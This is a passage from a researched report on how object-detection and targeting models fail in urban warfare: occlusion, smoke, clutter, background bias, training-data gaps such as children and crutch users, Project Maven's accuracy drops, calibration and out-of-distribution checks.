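The likely explanation is that the models start by computing features from small patches of the picture. A solid block leaves some patches intact, so the model can still use the visible half of a tank, whereas streaks and dots damage almost every patch. Maps of which parts of the picture influenced the result support this. With a solid block, the influence stayed on the visible part of the vehicle. With rain over 20 per cent of the picture, it began to spread into the background, and at 70 per cent most of it lay outside the vehicle.

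In one case, extra training on clear pictures made this worse. Retraining only the last step of a CLIP model raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 56 to 84 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 88). But when dots covered 30 per cent of the picture, the retrained model was right 43 per cent of the time and the original 49 per cent. Retraining the whole model avoided this loss. A developer who tested only on clear pictures would have chosen the model with the retrained last step over the original, and it would have performed worse in bad weather.

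The study used artificial cover and included no people. A person has fewer distinctive parts than a tank, and a railing that hides a tenth of a man may hide his entire rifle. The model can then miss an armed man or mistake the railing for a gun.

Crowds cause trouble at a later step, when the software removes overlapping boxes. If two people are each 12 pixels high and 4 wide, and one is a single pixel to the side of the other, their boxes overlap by 60 per cent. If the software deletes one of any two boxes that overlap by more than half, only one box remains on the screen, although the model found both people. When one of them is a fighter and the other a child, the operator may not learn that the child is there.

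In video, walls also cause tracking errors. Suppose an armed man walks into a covered passage and an unarmed man of similar build comes out. The tracker may treat them as one person and assign the armed man's history to the unarmed man, misidentifying a civilian even if every detection was correct.

A moving camera can recover part of what scattered cover hides. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier drone system, published in 2021, which combined thermal images from many points along its path so that leaves blurred out and the people beneath them remained visible. It found 38 of 42 people hidden in forests. But it flew at walking pace, about 35 metres up, over people who kept still and were warmer than their surroundings. Over a city at war, a drone flying that low and slowly would be an easy target, and the people below would seldom keep still.

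### Shade, glare and smoke

When the sun is 20 degrees above the horizon, an adult's shadow is 4.7 metres long, or 34 pixels in the example, while the adult seen from overhead is only 4 pixels wide. The shadow can therefore be the clearest trace of a person. It shows an outline without colour or thickness, and the outline changes with the slope of the ground, so a broom's shadow may be hard to tell from a rifle's. In a narrow street entirely in shade, a person casts no such shadow and barely contrasts with the road, so the model computes weak edges and the score may stay below the threshold.

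Glare causes the opposite error, since the system can mistake a bright reflection for a target. *Detection* (2020) analysed infrared recordings of a small boat to examine the usual defence, which is to search for a bright block of several pixels rather than a single bright pixel. Larger blocks average out the noise, so the system finds the boat from further away, but beyond a certain size the block contains more water than boat and the range falls. The same trade-off applies to a person a few pixels wide in a street with windows and puddles.

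Smoke mixes grey into every pixel. If it lets 30 per cent of the light through, a difference of 50 brightness levels between a coat and a wall shrinks to 15, while the camera's noise stays the same. Shuvo and colleagues simulated a mild version of this, with light fog, slight motion blur and changes in contrast. At its working threshold, their detector found 56 per cent of the targets (its recall), and 62 per cent of its detections were correct (its precision). Both figures were about ten points lower than on the simulated night-vision pictures. Mean average precision hardly differed, so a user who looked only at that measure would have missed the drop in recall. The researchers had trained a separate model for each condition, and a detector trained only on clear pictures would probably do worse in fog. The smoke of a burning building is also much thicker than the fog they simulated.

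Dust and rubble change the objects as well as the view. A burnt-out car without wheels or paint has lost many of the features that identify it as a car, and the bent steel bars that stick out of broken concrete can be as long and thick as a rifle barrel. Few training datasets contain many pictures of objects like these.

### Objects that look like targets

Rubble is only one source of clutter, which in this field means anything in the scene that resembles a target. Rooftops have water tanks and pipes on tripods, and people in the street carry tools, crutches and rolled carpets. The model computes features from these objects, and some match those of a weapon or a soldier closely enough to pass the threshold. More pixels help if the lookalike differs from the target in detail, but they also reveal more small objects that the detector can get wrong.

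The US Army's night-vision laboratory has long treated clutter as raising the resolution needed to find a target. According to *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*, the laboratory describes how hard a terrain is to search by the *n*₅₀ needed to find a target there. If clutter in the street raised the *n*₅₀ for noticing a person from 1 to 2, the observer's chance of noticing them would fall from 92 to 43 per cent under the formula above, with the same camera at the same distance.

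A threshold that works in one place can also let through too many errors in another. Venkat and Anjali set the threshold of a standard detector at one mountain location to produce a fixed number of false detections per frame. At new locations it produced between 1.7 and 3.4 times as many. They also describe a 2023 case in which two researchers ran a detector over 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker. The detector had done well on a standard set of test pictures, but on the real footage it labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people and missed members of the search team.

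The same clutter hides real people. In Venkat and Anjali's drone tests, a person keeping still in earth-coloured clothes was among the top 16 detections in at most 7.5 per cent of frames when the drone was at 60 metres or higher. The same person in a bright vest was among them in up to 100 per cent of frames at 90 metres. Each group had fewer than a hundred frames, and the person's pose changed from one height to the next, so the exact figures mean little. But civilians sheltering among rubble in dusty clothes look more like the person in earth-coloured clothes than the person in the vest.

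### When the background decides

Models also use the surroundings as evidence about the object. If most training pictures of boats show water, the model may depend on water to recognize a boat. Zlotnikov and colleagues trace earlier research on this problem. In 2020, Saha and colleagues made detectors miss objects by altering only the background, and in 2021 Xiao and colleagues found that models could often identify an object's class from the background alone.

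They measured the effect on current detectors by cutting objects out of photographs, pasting them onto other natural scenes and comparing the results with the originals. Depending on the detector, the number of missed objects rose by between 90 and 227 per cent. Mostly, the detectors proposed no box for the missed object at all, rather than proposing one with a low score. In the least fitting scenes, the share of objects for which the model proposed any box fell by 23 per cent, while the scores of the remaining boxes fell by only 3 per cent. Lowering the score threshold therefore recovers only part of the loss.

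Cutting and pasting can leave visible traces, so the researchers also sorted unedited photographs by how often each object normally occurs in that kind of scene. Detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least usual scenes than in moderately usual ones. They also did somewhat worse in the most usual scenes, which is unexpected if a familiar background simply helps detection.

False positives fell by between 33 and 61 per cent in the pasted pictures, but the researchers had picked backgrounds without any recognisable objects, so there was little in them to mistake for something else. A street contains much more that a detector could misidentify, so the fall does not show that an unfamiliar background makes a detector safer for civilians.

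The background can also lead a model that has to name a class to a wrong answer. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) grouped CLIP's answers by background and found that it tended to label pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object was unrelated. *SpurLens* (2025) found a similar error in models that answer questions about pictures. They reported absent objects more often when the objects' usual surroundings were present.

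None of these experiments used soldiers and civilians, but the same mechanism could make a model misidentify a bystander as a target. If its training pictures showed soldiers in trenches and at checkpoints, and civilians on shopping streets, the model could keep its loss low by learning the places instead of the people. It would then give a boy playing beside a sandbag wall a higher score for "soldier" because of the sandbags. The risk is greatest when he is small in the picture. Venkat and Anjali's small detector judges crops of 44 by 44 pixels, of which a person measuring 12 by 4 pixels would fill 2.5 per cent.

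The background is a valid clue as long as fighters and civilians are in different places. Human analysts use it too, and a figure climbing out of a tank is more likely to be a soldier than one at a market stall. In a besieged city, fighters and civilians use the same doorways and queue at the same wells, so the background is little help in telling them apart. A model that relies on it will make its mistakes where the two groups are closest together.

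## Why do training sets leave cases out, and how large is the gap?

A model that associates soldiers with trenches was probably trained on too few pictures of soldiers on shopping streets. Its training pictures may also lack people on crutches, children in cast-off army coats or tanks without turrets. Each would be a coverage gap, a kind of case that occurs in use but is absent or very rare in the training data. Such gaps can arise because nobody took the pictures, the case is rare, labellers made mistakes, or the war changed after the developers collected their data.

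### Pictures that nobody took or kept

Armed forces mostly film where they are already fighting. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said that Project Maven began with footage from the Middle East because US drones were flying there. The team also had access to several years of older recordings, but these were stored in cupboards and did not work with its current systems.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that when the team wanted to train a model to find submarines, it discovered that the navy's P-8 patrol planes wiped their hard drives after every mission. The team eventually got the data, after some resistance from the navy.

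Flight plans and storage rules determined what the models could learn, whether or not the missing cases mattered. A flight's purpose can also keep civilians out of the footage. A crew looking for fighters points its camera at suspected fighters, so a child at play would appear mainly by chance.

### Rare cases have little effect on training

A few pictures of a rare case may not be enough for a model to learn it. Suppose a training set shows 50,000 people, ten of them on crutches, and the model gives the correct class a score of 0.1 for each of the ten. A common loss function takes the negative logarithm of that score, which is 2.3 per picture, so the ten pictures add 23 to the total loss. Lowering the loss on each of the other 49,990 people by just 0.001 would reduce the total by about 50. If the model can't improve on both groups, training favours the common cases. A large model can often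 improve on both by memorising the ten pictures, but this may not help it recognise an eleventh person whose crutches look different.

*The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, describes a Google demonstration in which people drew shoes to train a system. Most drew plain shoes or trainers, and so few drew high heels that the system classed them as "not shoes". A developer can test whether a targeting system makes similar mistakes with any group of which there are pictures, so the post goes too far in arguing that there would be no way of knowing which minorities a system mistakes for legitimate targets. The claim is true of groups that nobody thought to test. The post adds that clear information about who died in an attack, and whether they were legitimate targets, is rare in war, so users may not discover the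 mistake afterwards either.

Recent models still have trouble with rare cases. *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about street pictures, to warn people with poor eyesight of hazards. The model found only 17 per cent of construction zones and 24 per cent of surface hazards. It did best on vehicles and pedestrians, which the study attributes to their distinctive looks and frequent appearance in training data. When asked about stairs, the model was correct for 95 per cent of the pictures, mostly because it tended to answer that there were none. If 95 of every 100 pictures contain no stairs, a program that always answers "no" gets the same score, so high overall accuracy can hide an almost complete failure on a rare case.

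### Wrong labels do most harm to small groups

Maven's team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label its images. Manson told The Wire China that the volunteers' work was poor and inconsistent, and that some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the pictures. The team then hired a series of companies, with mixed results. Labelling is still a problem, although the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

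Even a low error rate can make most of the labels for a small group wrong. Suppose 400 of the 50,000 people in a training set are children, and labellers mistake one child in a hundred for an adult and one adult in a hundred for a child. They correctly label 396 of the children, but they also label 496 of the 49,600 adults as children. More than half of the people labelled as children are adults, although 99 per cent of all the labels are correct.

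People can agree well about who is a child when the pictures are clear. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two people independently label pedestrians in street pictures as children or adults. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.83 and 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the labellers only had to judge pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, and the adult in the earlier drone example was 12 pixels high. At that size, labellers would have to guess, and they might give a child and a short adult the same label.

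Labelling errors also remain in published data with simpler categories. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) removed 75 pictures from its test because they were labelled as powered wheelchairs but described in their source collection as self-propelled.

### The war changes after the developers collect their data

A training set can be complete when developers finish it and go out of date later. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so the Americans couldn't use the models to judge whether a strike had destroyed its target. Developers could have filled the snow gap before the war, since it snows in Ukraine every winter. Examples of wrecked modern tanks are harder to collect in advance, because few modern tanks are wrecked outside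 war.

The team gathered new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. Detection improved, but the process took time. A force that relies on such models in the first days of a war may have to fight before it has the images needed to retrain them.

Bateman and Manson also mentioned "algorithmic drift", the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with continued use. Accuracy falls because the people, weapons and places in front of the camera change while the model stays the same. In a besieged city, for example, civilians may start to push handcarts, carry firewood in long bundles and wear whatever warm clothes they can find, including military ones.

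Fighters also change their appearance on purpose. Law in Action's *Smart Weapons Who Make Many Mistakes* points out that pedestrians have no reason to fool a self-driving car, whereas soldiers work hard to blend into foliage. If fighters learn that a detector looks for rifles, they can wrap their rifles in carpets. Retraining the detector on pictures of carpets with rifles inside would then endanger people carrying ordinary carpets.

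### Failures that nobody can list in advance

In *Known Unknowns*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) generalises from such problems to autonomous systems. To perform as intended, a system has to collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and in line with the data for which its developers built and tested it. War zones are harsh, change quickly and contain opponents who try to deceive the system, so its data will sometimes fail to meet these requirements, and it may do worse in use than it did in tests. Holland Michel concludes that some failures are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. He calls them "known unknowns" because users can know that they will happen without knowing what they will be.

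Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* explains that soldiers can watch for an error if tests have revealed it, such as a targeting camera mistaking trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor was never tested on radiators and mistakes a cluster of hot ones for people, soldiers have no reason to doubt the result until the shooting is over.

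The article also describes an October 2020 demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company was showing that its software could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a person walking through a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. The company had presumably prepared the vehicle comparison with care, but the demonstration was not about telling people from trees.

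However many cases developers list, a city will contain others. UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel as saying that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous systems are unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This argument is more convincing for the whole list of possible cases than for each case on it, because some gaps can be foreseen. Critics of autonomous weapons thought of toy guns without seeing any training data, and developers can collect pictures of toy guns. Autonomous systems may not be unique either, since human soldiers also make mistakes that nobody predicted.

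### Estimating how often unseen cases will turn up

Developers can estimate how often a system will meet cases that its training data lack, even though they don't know what those cases are. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs only two counts:

$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Suppose developers have 50,000 labelled examples of people and sort them by situation, such as "woman carrying a mattress" or "boy on a roof with a kite". If 400 situations appear only once, the estimate is 400/50,000, or 0.8 per cent, so about 80 of every 10,000 people the system observes would be in a situation missing from the training data.

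This works because the next person the system observes is in much the same position as someone removed at random from the 50,000. The removed person's situation is missing from the remaining 49,999 only if that person is one of the 400 whose situation appeared once. The chance of that is 0.8 per cent, so the next person has about the same chance of being in a situation missing from the data.

The estimate can be accurate. Suppose a city has 1,000 unusual situations, each of which applies to one person in 100,000. In a random sample of 50,000 people, each situation appears 0.5 times on average. About 607 of the situations will not appear, and about 303 will appear exactly once. The 607 missing situations together apply to 0.61 per cent of the city's people. Developers who have only the sample can estimate this share by dividing the 303 situations that appeared once by the 50,000 people sampled,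 which also gives 0.61 per cent.

The next table shows how likely a single kind of case is to be missing from a random sample of 50,000 people.

| How often the case occurs | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample has none | Expected number among 1 million people observed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | almost 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 10 |
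| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 | 95% | 1 |

The estimate also supports part of Holland Michel's argument. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, the chance that a system observes 1,000 people without meeting an unseen situation is about 1 in 3,000. Its users can be almost certain that one will occur, but they can't tell from the calculation what it will be. The model may still choose the right class in an unseen situation. If it did so nine times in ten, there would be 8 errors of this kind per 10,000 people, compared with 80 if it got them all wrong.

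The estimate can be misleading for several reasons. One is that labelled people often come from video, where the same person appears in frame after frame. Suppose the 50,000 labels show only 5,000 different people, each in ten frames. Every situation then appears at least ten times, so the estimate is zero. If we instead counted each person once, and 400 situations involved only one person each, the estimate would be 400/5,000, or 8 per cent.

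The estimate also depends on how finely the developers divide the situations. "Man with a broom" may appear a hundred times, but "man with a broom on a staircase at dusk" only once. If the developers kept making finer divisions, every example would eventually be the only one of its kind and the estimate would reach 100 per cent. The right division separates cases the model treats differently, but developers seldom know beforehand which those are.

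The most serious weakness is that the estimate assumes the system will meet the same mix of cases as the people who collected the pictures. Moving the system to a new city breaks this assumption. Suppose 3 per cent of the people there carry long poles for market stalls, which nobody did where the developers filmed. At least 300 of every 10,000 people are in a situation the pictures don't show, but the calculation still gives 80. The old pictures can't correct this error, so developers would have to film in the new city and count again.

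### 720,000 combinations

The number of situations grows quickly because each detail can combine with every other. A modest list might have 6 body types, 20 held objects, 10 postures, 8 lighting conditions, 15 backgrounds and 5 camera angles, which makes 720,000 combinations. A training set of 50,000 people would cover about 7 per cent of them if each person showed a different one. Adding one more detail, such as four levels of how much a wall hides the body, raises the total to 2.88 million.

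The usual reply is that a network doesn't need to see every combination. If it learns what a broom looks like and separately learns how dusk changes a picture, it can recognise a broom at dusk without having seen the two together. In the best case, it would need only enough examples of each of the 64 items on the list (6 + 20 + 10 + 8 + 15 + 5). Spread evenly, 50,000 people would provide 2,500 examples of each held object and 10,000 of each camera angle. Many of the 720,000 combinations are also too rare to matter.

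Some details change how others look, so the model needs examples of them in combination. A broom has a different shape from overhead than from the side, and the shape changes again if the person holding it crouches. There are 1,000 ways to combine 20 objects, 5 angles and 10 postures, so a training set of 50,000 people would average 50 for each combination. Real collections are uneven, so some combinations would have hundreds of examples and others none.

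The experiments on detectors give some support to both sides. A CLIP model with no special training sorted military vehicles far better than chance, so networks can recognise things in combinations they haven't seen. But detectors missed many more objects after Zlotnikov and colleagues pasted them onto other scenes. If the models had learned objects and backgrounds separately, the new backgrounds should have made little difference.

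If developers photograph every held object in many places and lights, training encourages the network to recognize the object itself. But if rifles appear only in trenches and brooms only in courtyards in the training pictures, the network may misclassify a broom in a trench.

### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

According to *Point, click, destroy*, the success rate of Maven's models fell from 70 per cent to 30 per cent when US forces took them from Afghanistan to the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson went further, telling The Wire China that the models "couldn't recognize anything" there and that their accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower.

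Both accounts rely on Manson's research, so neither independently confirms the other. She conducted more than 200 interviews for the book, according to its publisher's page, W. W. Norton's *Project Maven* (2026). Neither account defines success or gives the number of images in the test. The definition matters because missed objects and false reports have very different consequences for civilians. If the figure is recall, the models went from missing three objects in ten to missing seven. If it is precision, seven in ten of their reports in the Philippines were wrong.

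It is also uncertain why the models failed. Manson mentions that both the objects and the background were different in the Philippines, so either or both could be the cause.

Counting the rare situations in the Afghan footage would not have predicted this drop, because even a huge and varied set of that footage, with hardly any situation appearing only once, would have contained no jungle. But a move from desert to jungle is a bigger change than most moves between cities, so the drop doesn't predict how a model would perform when moved from one city to another in the same region.

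The collapse in the Philippines and a similar one in Ukraine happened several years ago. Since 2023, the Americans have worked hard to collect pictures of Chinese ships before any war over Taiwan, but Manson said in the same interview that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it to be. Some of the boats that carry the software have only one camera. A drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking, so pictures of the right objects do not help much if they were all taken through a clean lens.

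### Children are harder to detect than adults

The closest measurements of who is missing from training data come from research on self-driving cars. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, examined the 24 best methods on a standard test of pedestrian detection and found that all of them missed children more often than adults.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight newer detectors and 8,311 street pictures from Europe and the United States. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The rates for men and women differed by about one point overall, but at night the rate was noticeably higher for women.

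The gap between people with light and dark skin was less than half a point, but that figure comes only from the American pictures. The researchers did not label skin tone in the three European sets, which showed too few people with dark skin. A group that is scarce in the training data is often scarce in the test data too, and then nobody can measure how well the system detects it.

A shortage of training pictures may not explain the whole gap for children, who also appear smaller in the picture. Their size could matter much more in drone images than in these tests, which left out anyone under 50 pixels tall.

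These studies counted missed pedestrians, which are the dangerous error for a car. They did not measure how often a detector would class a child as a fighter, but a missed child can also contribute to a wrong decision to attack. Suppose there are 40 adults and 20 children in a street, and a detector misses 20 per cent of the adults and 40 per cent of the children. It misses eight adults and eight children, so children make up half of the people missed but only a third of the crowd. Holland Michel described a similar danger to Popular Science, in which a reconnaissance drone wrongly classes an area as having few civilians. Soldiers who act on that assessment would not necessarily know it was faulty, and might have no time to check.

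*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) tested how well off-the-shelf tools recognise children in captioned photographs. A language model that read the captions, combined with Amazon's face-analysis software, identified 75 per cent of the pictures with children. Many of the failures occurred because the child's face was hidden or too small. Drone pictures have no captions and seldom show a usable face, so neither tool would help much over a city.

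*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight pedestrian detectors, including current general-purpose ones, and found that their miss rates varied with pose. The study compared people by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they faced and which of their joints were hidden. In a city under fire, people crouch, crawl and carry one another, and pictures of ordinary street traffic contain few examples of this.

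### Crutches and wheelchairs

People with disabilities are rare in most collections of street pictures, and the collections made to include them also have gaps. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with more than 17,000 pictures of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. Another collection has 5,819 pictures and also includes walking sticks and mobility scooters.

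*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) presents a dataset of volunteers filmed outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers. Its nine categories include people pushing an empty wheelchair. Volunteers make it possible to film enough examples of a rare case, but they use the equipment the researchers provide, so home-made crutches or a wheelbarrow carrying an injured man would still be missing.

War makes this gap more serious because it leaves many people with injured or missing legs. A detector that mistakes sticks for rifles might also classify a person with a crutch as armed. None of these studies tested for that error.

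In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, every model found a smaller share of the powered wheelchairs, the less common type, than of the manual ones. The test contained 147 pictures of manual wheelchairs and 47 of powered ones, so the differences between models are uncertain.

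## Can a system tell that it has met something it was not trained on?

No training set covers every case, so it would help if a system could detect an unfamiliar case and pass it to a person. The system's confidence score may not reveal such cases, because a system can give high scores while getting most cases wrong, as a US Air Force test showed. A system might therefore misidentify a man on home-made crutches with high confidence, even if the training pictures showed nobody like him.

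Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program first worked with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

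Military Times, which dates the test to 2021, writes that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions". Simpson mentioned only that the sensor, angle and number of missiles changed. He didn't give the number of pictures or explain how the program computed its confidence, and the targets were missiles, not people. The test therefore illustrates overconfidence but gives a poor estimate of how often it occurs.

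### Measuring whether scores can be trusted

A system is calibrated if its scores match the share of its answers that are correct. If it gives 100 predictions a score of 0.8 each, 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). To measure calibration, researchers group the predictions by score and compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers. The table shows this comparison for an invented system that makes 1,000 reports in the city where its developers took their pictures and 1,000 in a new city.

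| Average score | Reports in each city | Correct in the old city | Correct in the new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 94% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 78% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 200 | 61% | 40% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{score}_m\bigr|$$

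Here *n* is the number of reports and *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*. In the old city the gaps are 1, 2 and 1 percentage points, which gives an error of 1.3 points. In the new city the gaps are 25, 30 and 20 points, and the error is 25.5 points. If every report in the Air Force test had a score of about 0.9, the error was 65 points.

A system can be well calibrated and still fail completely on a rare kind of case, because calibration is measured over groups of reports. If 500 reports each have a score of 0.95 and 475 of them are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But the 25 wrong reports could all be about children with toy guns, and the system could be wrong about every such child it observes.

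Guo and colleagues found that a large network from the 2010s was more accurate than a small one from the 1990s, but that its scores were much too high. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the scores. A correction called temperature scaling worked well on most of their datasets. Developers divide every raw score by the same number *T* before applying softmax, and choose *T* so that the resulting scores fit labelled pictures they kept out of training. With a *T* of 2, the raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 in the earlier example would become 1.0, 0.25 and −0.5, and the score for "armed person" would drop from 0.79 to 0.59. The order of the classes stays the same, so the correction never changes which class the network picks.

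The correction assumes that the pictures used to choose *T* come from the same distribution as the pictures the system sees in use. In the earlier example, a short dark line in someone's hands got a score of 0.6 for "armed". If only one such line in ten is a rifle in a new city, the correct score would be 0.1, but neither the network nor *T* reflects the change.

Recent experiments confirm that the correction often fails after a shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections of this kind helped with familiar pictures and mild distortions, but could make calibration worse than no correction under severe shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on overhead images of the Earth, with *T* chosen on clear images. At one level of cloud, the correction raised the average calibration error from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on overhead images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for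 general-purpose models.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) chose *T* on one collection of chest X-rays and applied it to another. The models became more confident in their wrong answers in all four settings because *T* was below 1. A value below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1, so the correction raised the scores of wrong answers as well as right ones.

*Beyond Overconfidence* found that, after correction, newer models' calibration error stayed below that of older models even under severe shifts.

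### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a common type of network, confidence scores eventually rise as pictures become less like the training data. These networks use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

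A ReLU network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each class's raw score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards in a straight line. It cannot return to a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the differences between the raw scores grow steadily, unless two classes have identical weights there. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a softmax score of 0.88, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. The leading class's softmax score therefore approaches 1 as the input moves further from the training data.

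Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so they also measured confidence on real images. The table shows the average top score of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The last column is for a network that they also trained to score all ten classes equally when given random noise.

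| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| The ten familiar classes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The ordinary network gave somewhat lower scores to unfamiliar pictures, but these were still far above 0.10, the lowest possible top score with ten classes. The extra training solved this problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers. It made no difference for photographs of other objects, which look most like the familiar classes, and a toy gun would belong in this group.

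### Checks based on scores and features

A separate check can test whether a picture is familiar, meaning similar to the training data, before anyone relies on the class the system assigns to it. To compare such checks, researchers usually set each one to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures as familiar, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. They also report the AUROC, the chance that the check rates a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. A check that guessed would have an AUROC of 50 per cent.

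The simplest check flags every picture whose highest softmax score is below a threshold. It catches pictures for which no class scores clearly higher than the others, but it misses those the network misclassifies with confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell cars from trucks. If a dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the model may confidently label it a truck.

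A variant uses the highest raw score, and would catch the earlier example in which all the raw scores were ten lower but softmax gave the same result. However, when Li and colleagues tested 14 models with several score-based checks, including this one, the checks accepted over 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures on average. The checks also flagged familiar but ambiguous pictures, such as those showing objects from two classes. They might therefore flag a soldier standing in front of a truck but miss a child with a toy gun.

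Another check uses the network's features, the numbers it computes just before it scores the classes. Developers average the features of the training pictures in each class. For a new picture, the software measures the distance from its features to the nearest class average, usually allowing for how much the training features vary in each direction. It flags the picture if the distance is too large. This can catch an object that gets a confident score despite an unusual combination of features.

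The distance check fails when the network never learned the features that would set the new object apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not needed to distinguish cats from dogs during training, so their features overlapped. The distance check's AUROC was 53.7 per cent, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a network trained only to separate armed people from people with empty hands may compute nearly the same features for a rifle and a toy.

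Even if the network computes a useful feature, hundreds of irrelevant ones can outweigh it when the distance is calculated. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the directions that best separated familiar pictures from a given unfamiliar set. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and the best directions for one set could make the check worse for another.

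### Several models, or a class for the unknown

Developers can also train several copies of a network from different random starting points and flag the pictures on which they disagree. One copy may identify rifles by their length and another by the shape of the magazine, so an umbrella could get a high score from the first and a low score from the second. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many ways of estimating uncertainty when the test data differed from the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises their results as showing that groups of models stayed calibrated where corrections such as temperature scaling fell short. However, five copies need about five times the computation, which is a problem on a small drone.

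The method misses errors that all copies share. If every long thin object in the training pictures was a rifle, all five copies may use that shape and agree that a boy with a stick is armed. More data of the same kind can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues used a related method, which estimates how uncertain a model's internal numbers remain after training. With more pictures of the three familiar classes, this uncertainty shrank and the method became worse at detecting other objects. The added pictures reduced uncertainty about how to tell the familiar classes apart but contained no information about anything else.

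Li and colleagues tested how far an explicit "unknown" class generalises beyond the examples developers put in it. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. The network correctly classed bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

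A similar method, outlier exposure, trains the network to score all its known classes equally when it sees any of a large set of unrelated pictures. This improved detection in most of the tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar classes by more than ten per cent. For a targeting system, the equivalent would be better detection of unknown objects but worse recognition of soldiers in smoke.

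### Why a toy gun is harder than television static

Researchers divide unfamiliar inputs into near and far ones. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes near inputs as new classes similar in meaning to the familiar ones, and far inputs as those with very different content or from a different domain. For a model that recognises rifles, a toy gun is near and a screen of television static is far.

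Each of these checks fails when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a known one. A toy gun gets a high score as a rifle because it has the features of a rifle, and for the same reason it lies close to the average rifle in feature space. Copies of the model that learned the same features agree that it is a rifle. Adding an "unknown" class works if developers include toy guns in it, but then toy guns are no longer missing from the training data, and developers still have to think of the next object.

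Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 paper, proved limits on what any such check can guarantee. They assume that the algorithm trains only on familiar data. Detection is "learnable" if, for every unfamiliar distribution in some permitted range, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best rule available to it as the training data grow.

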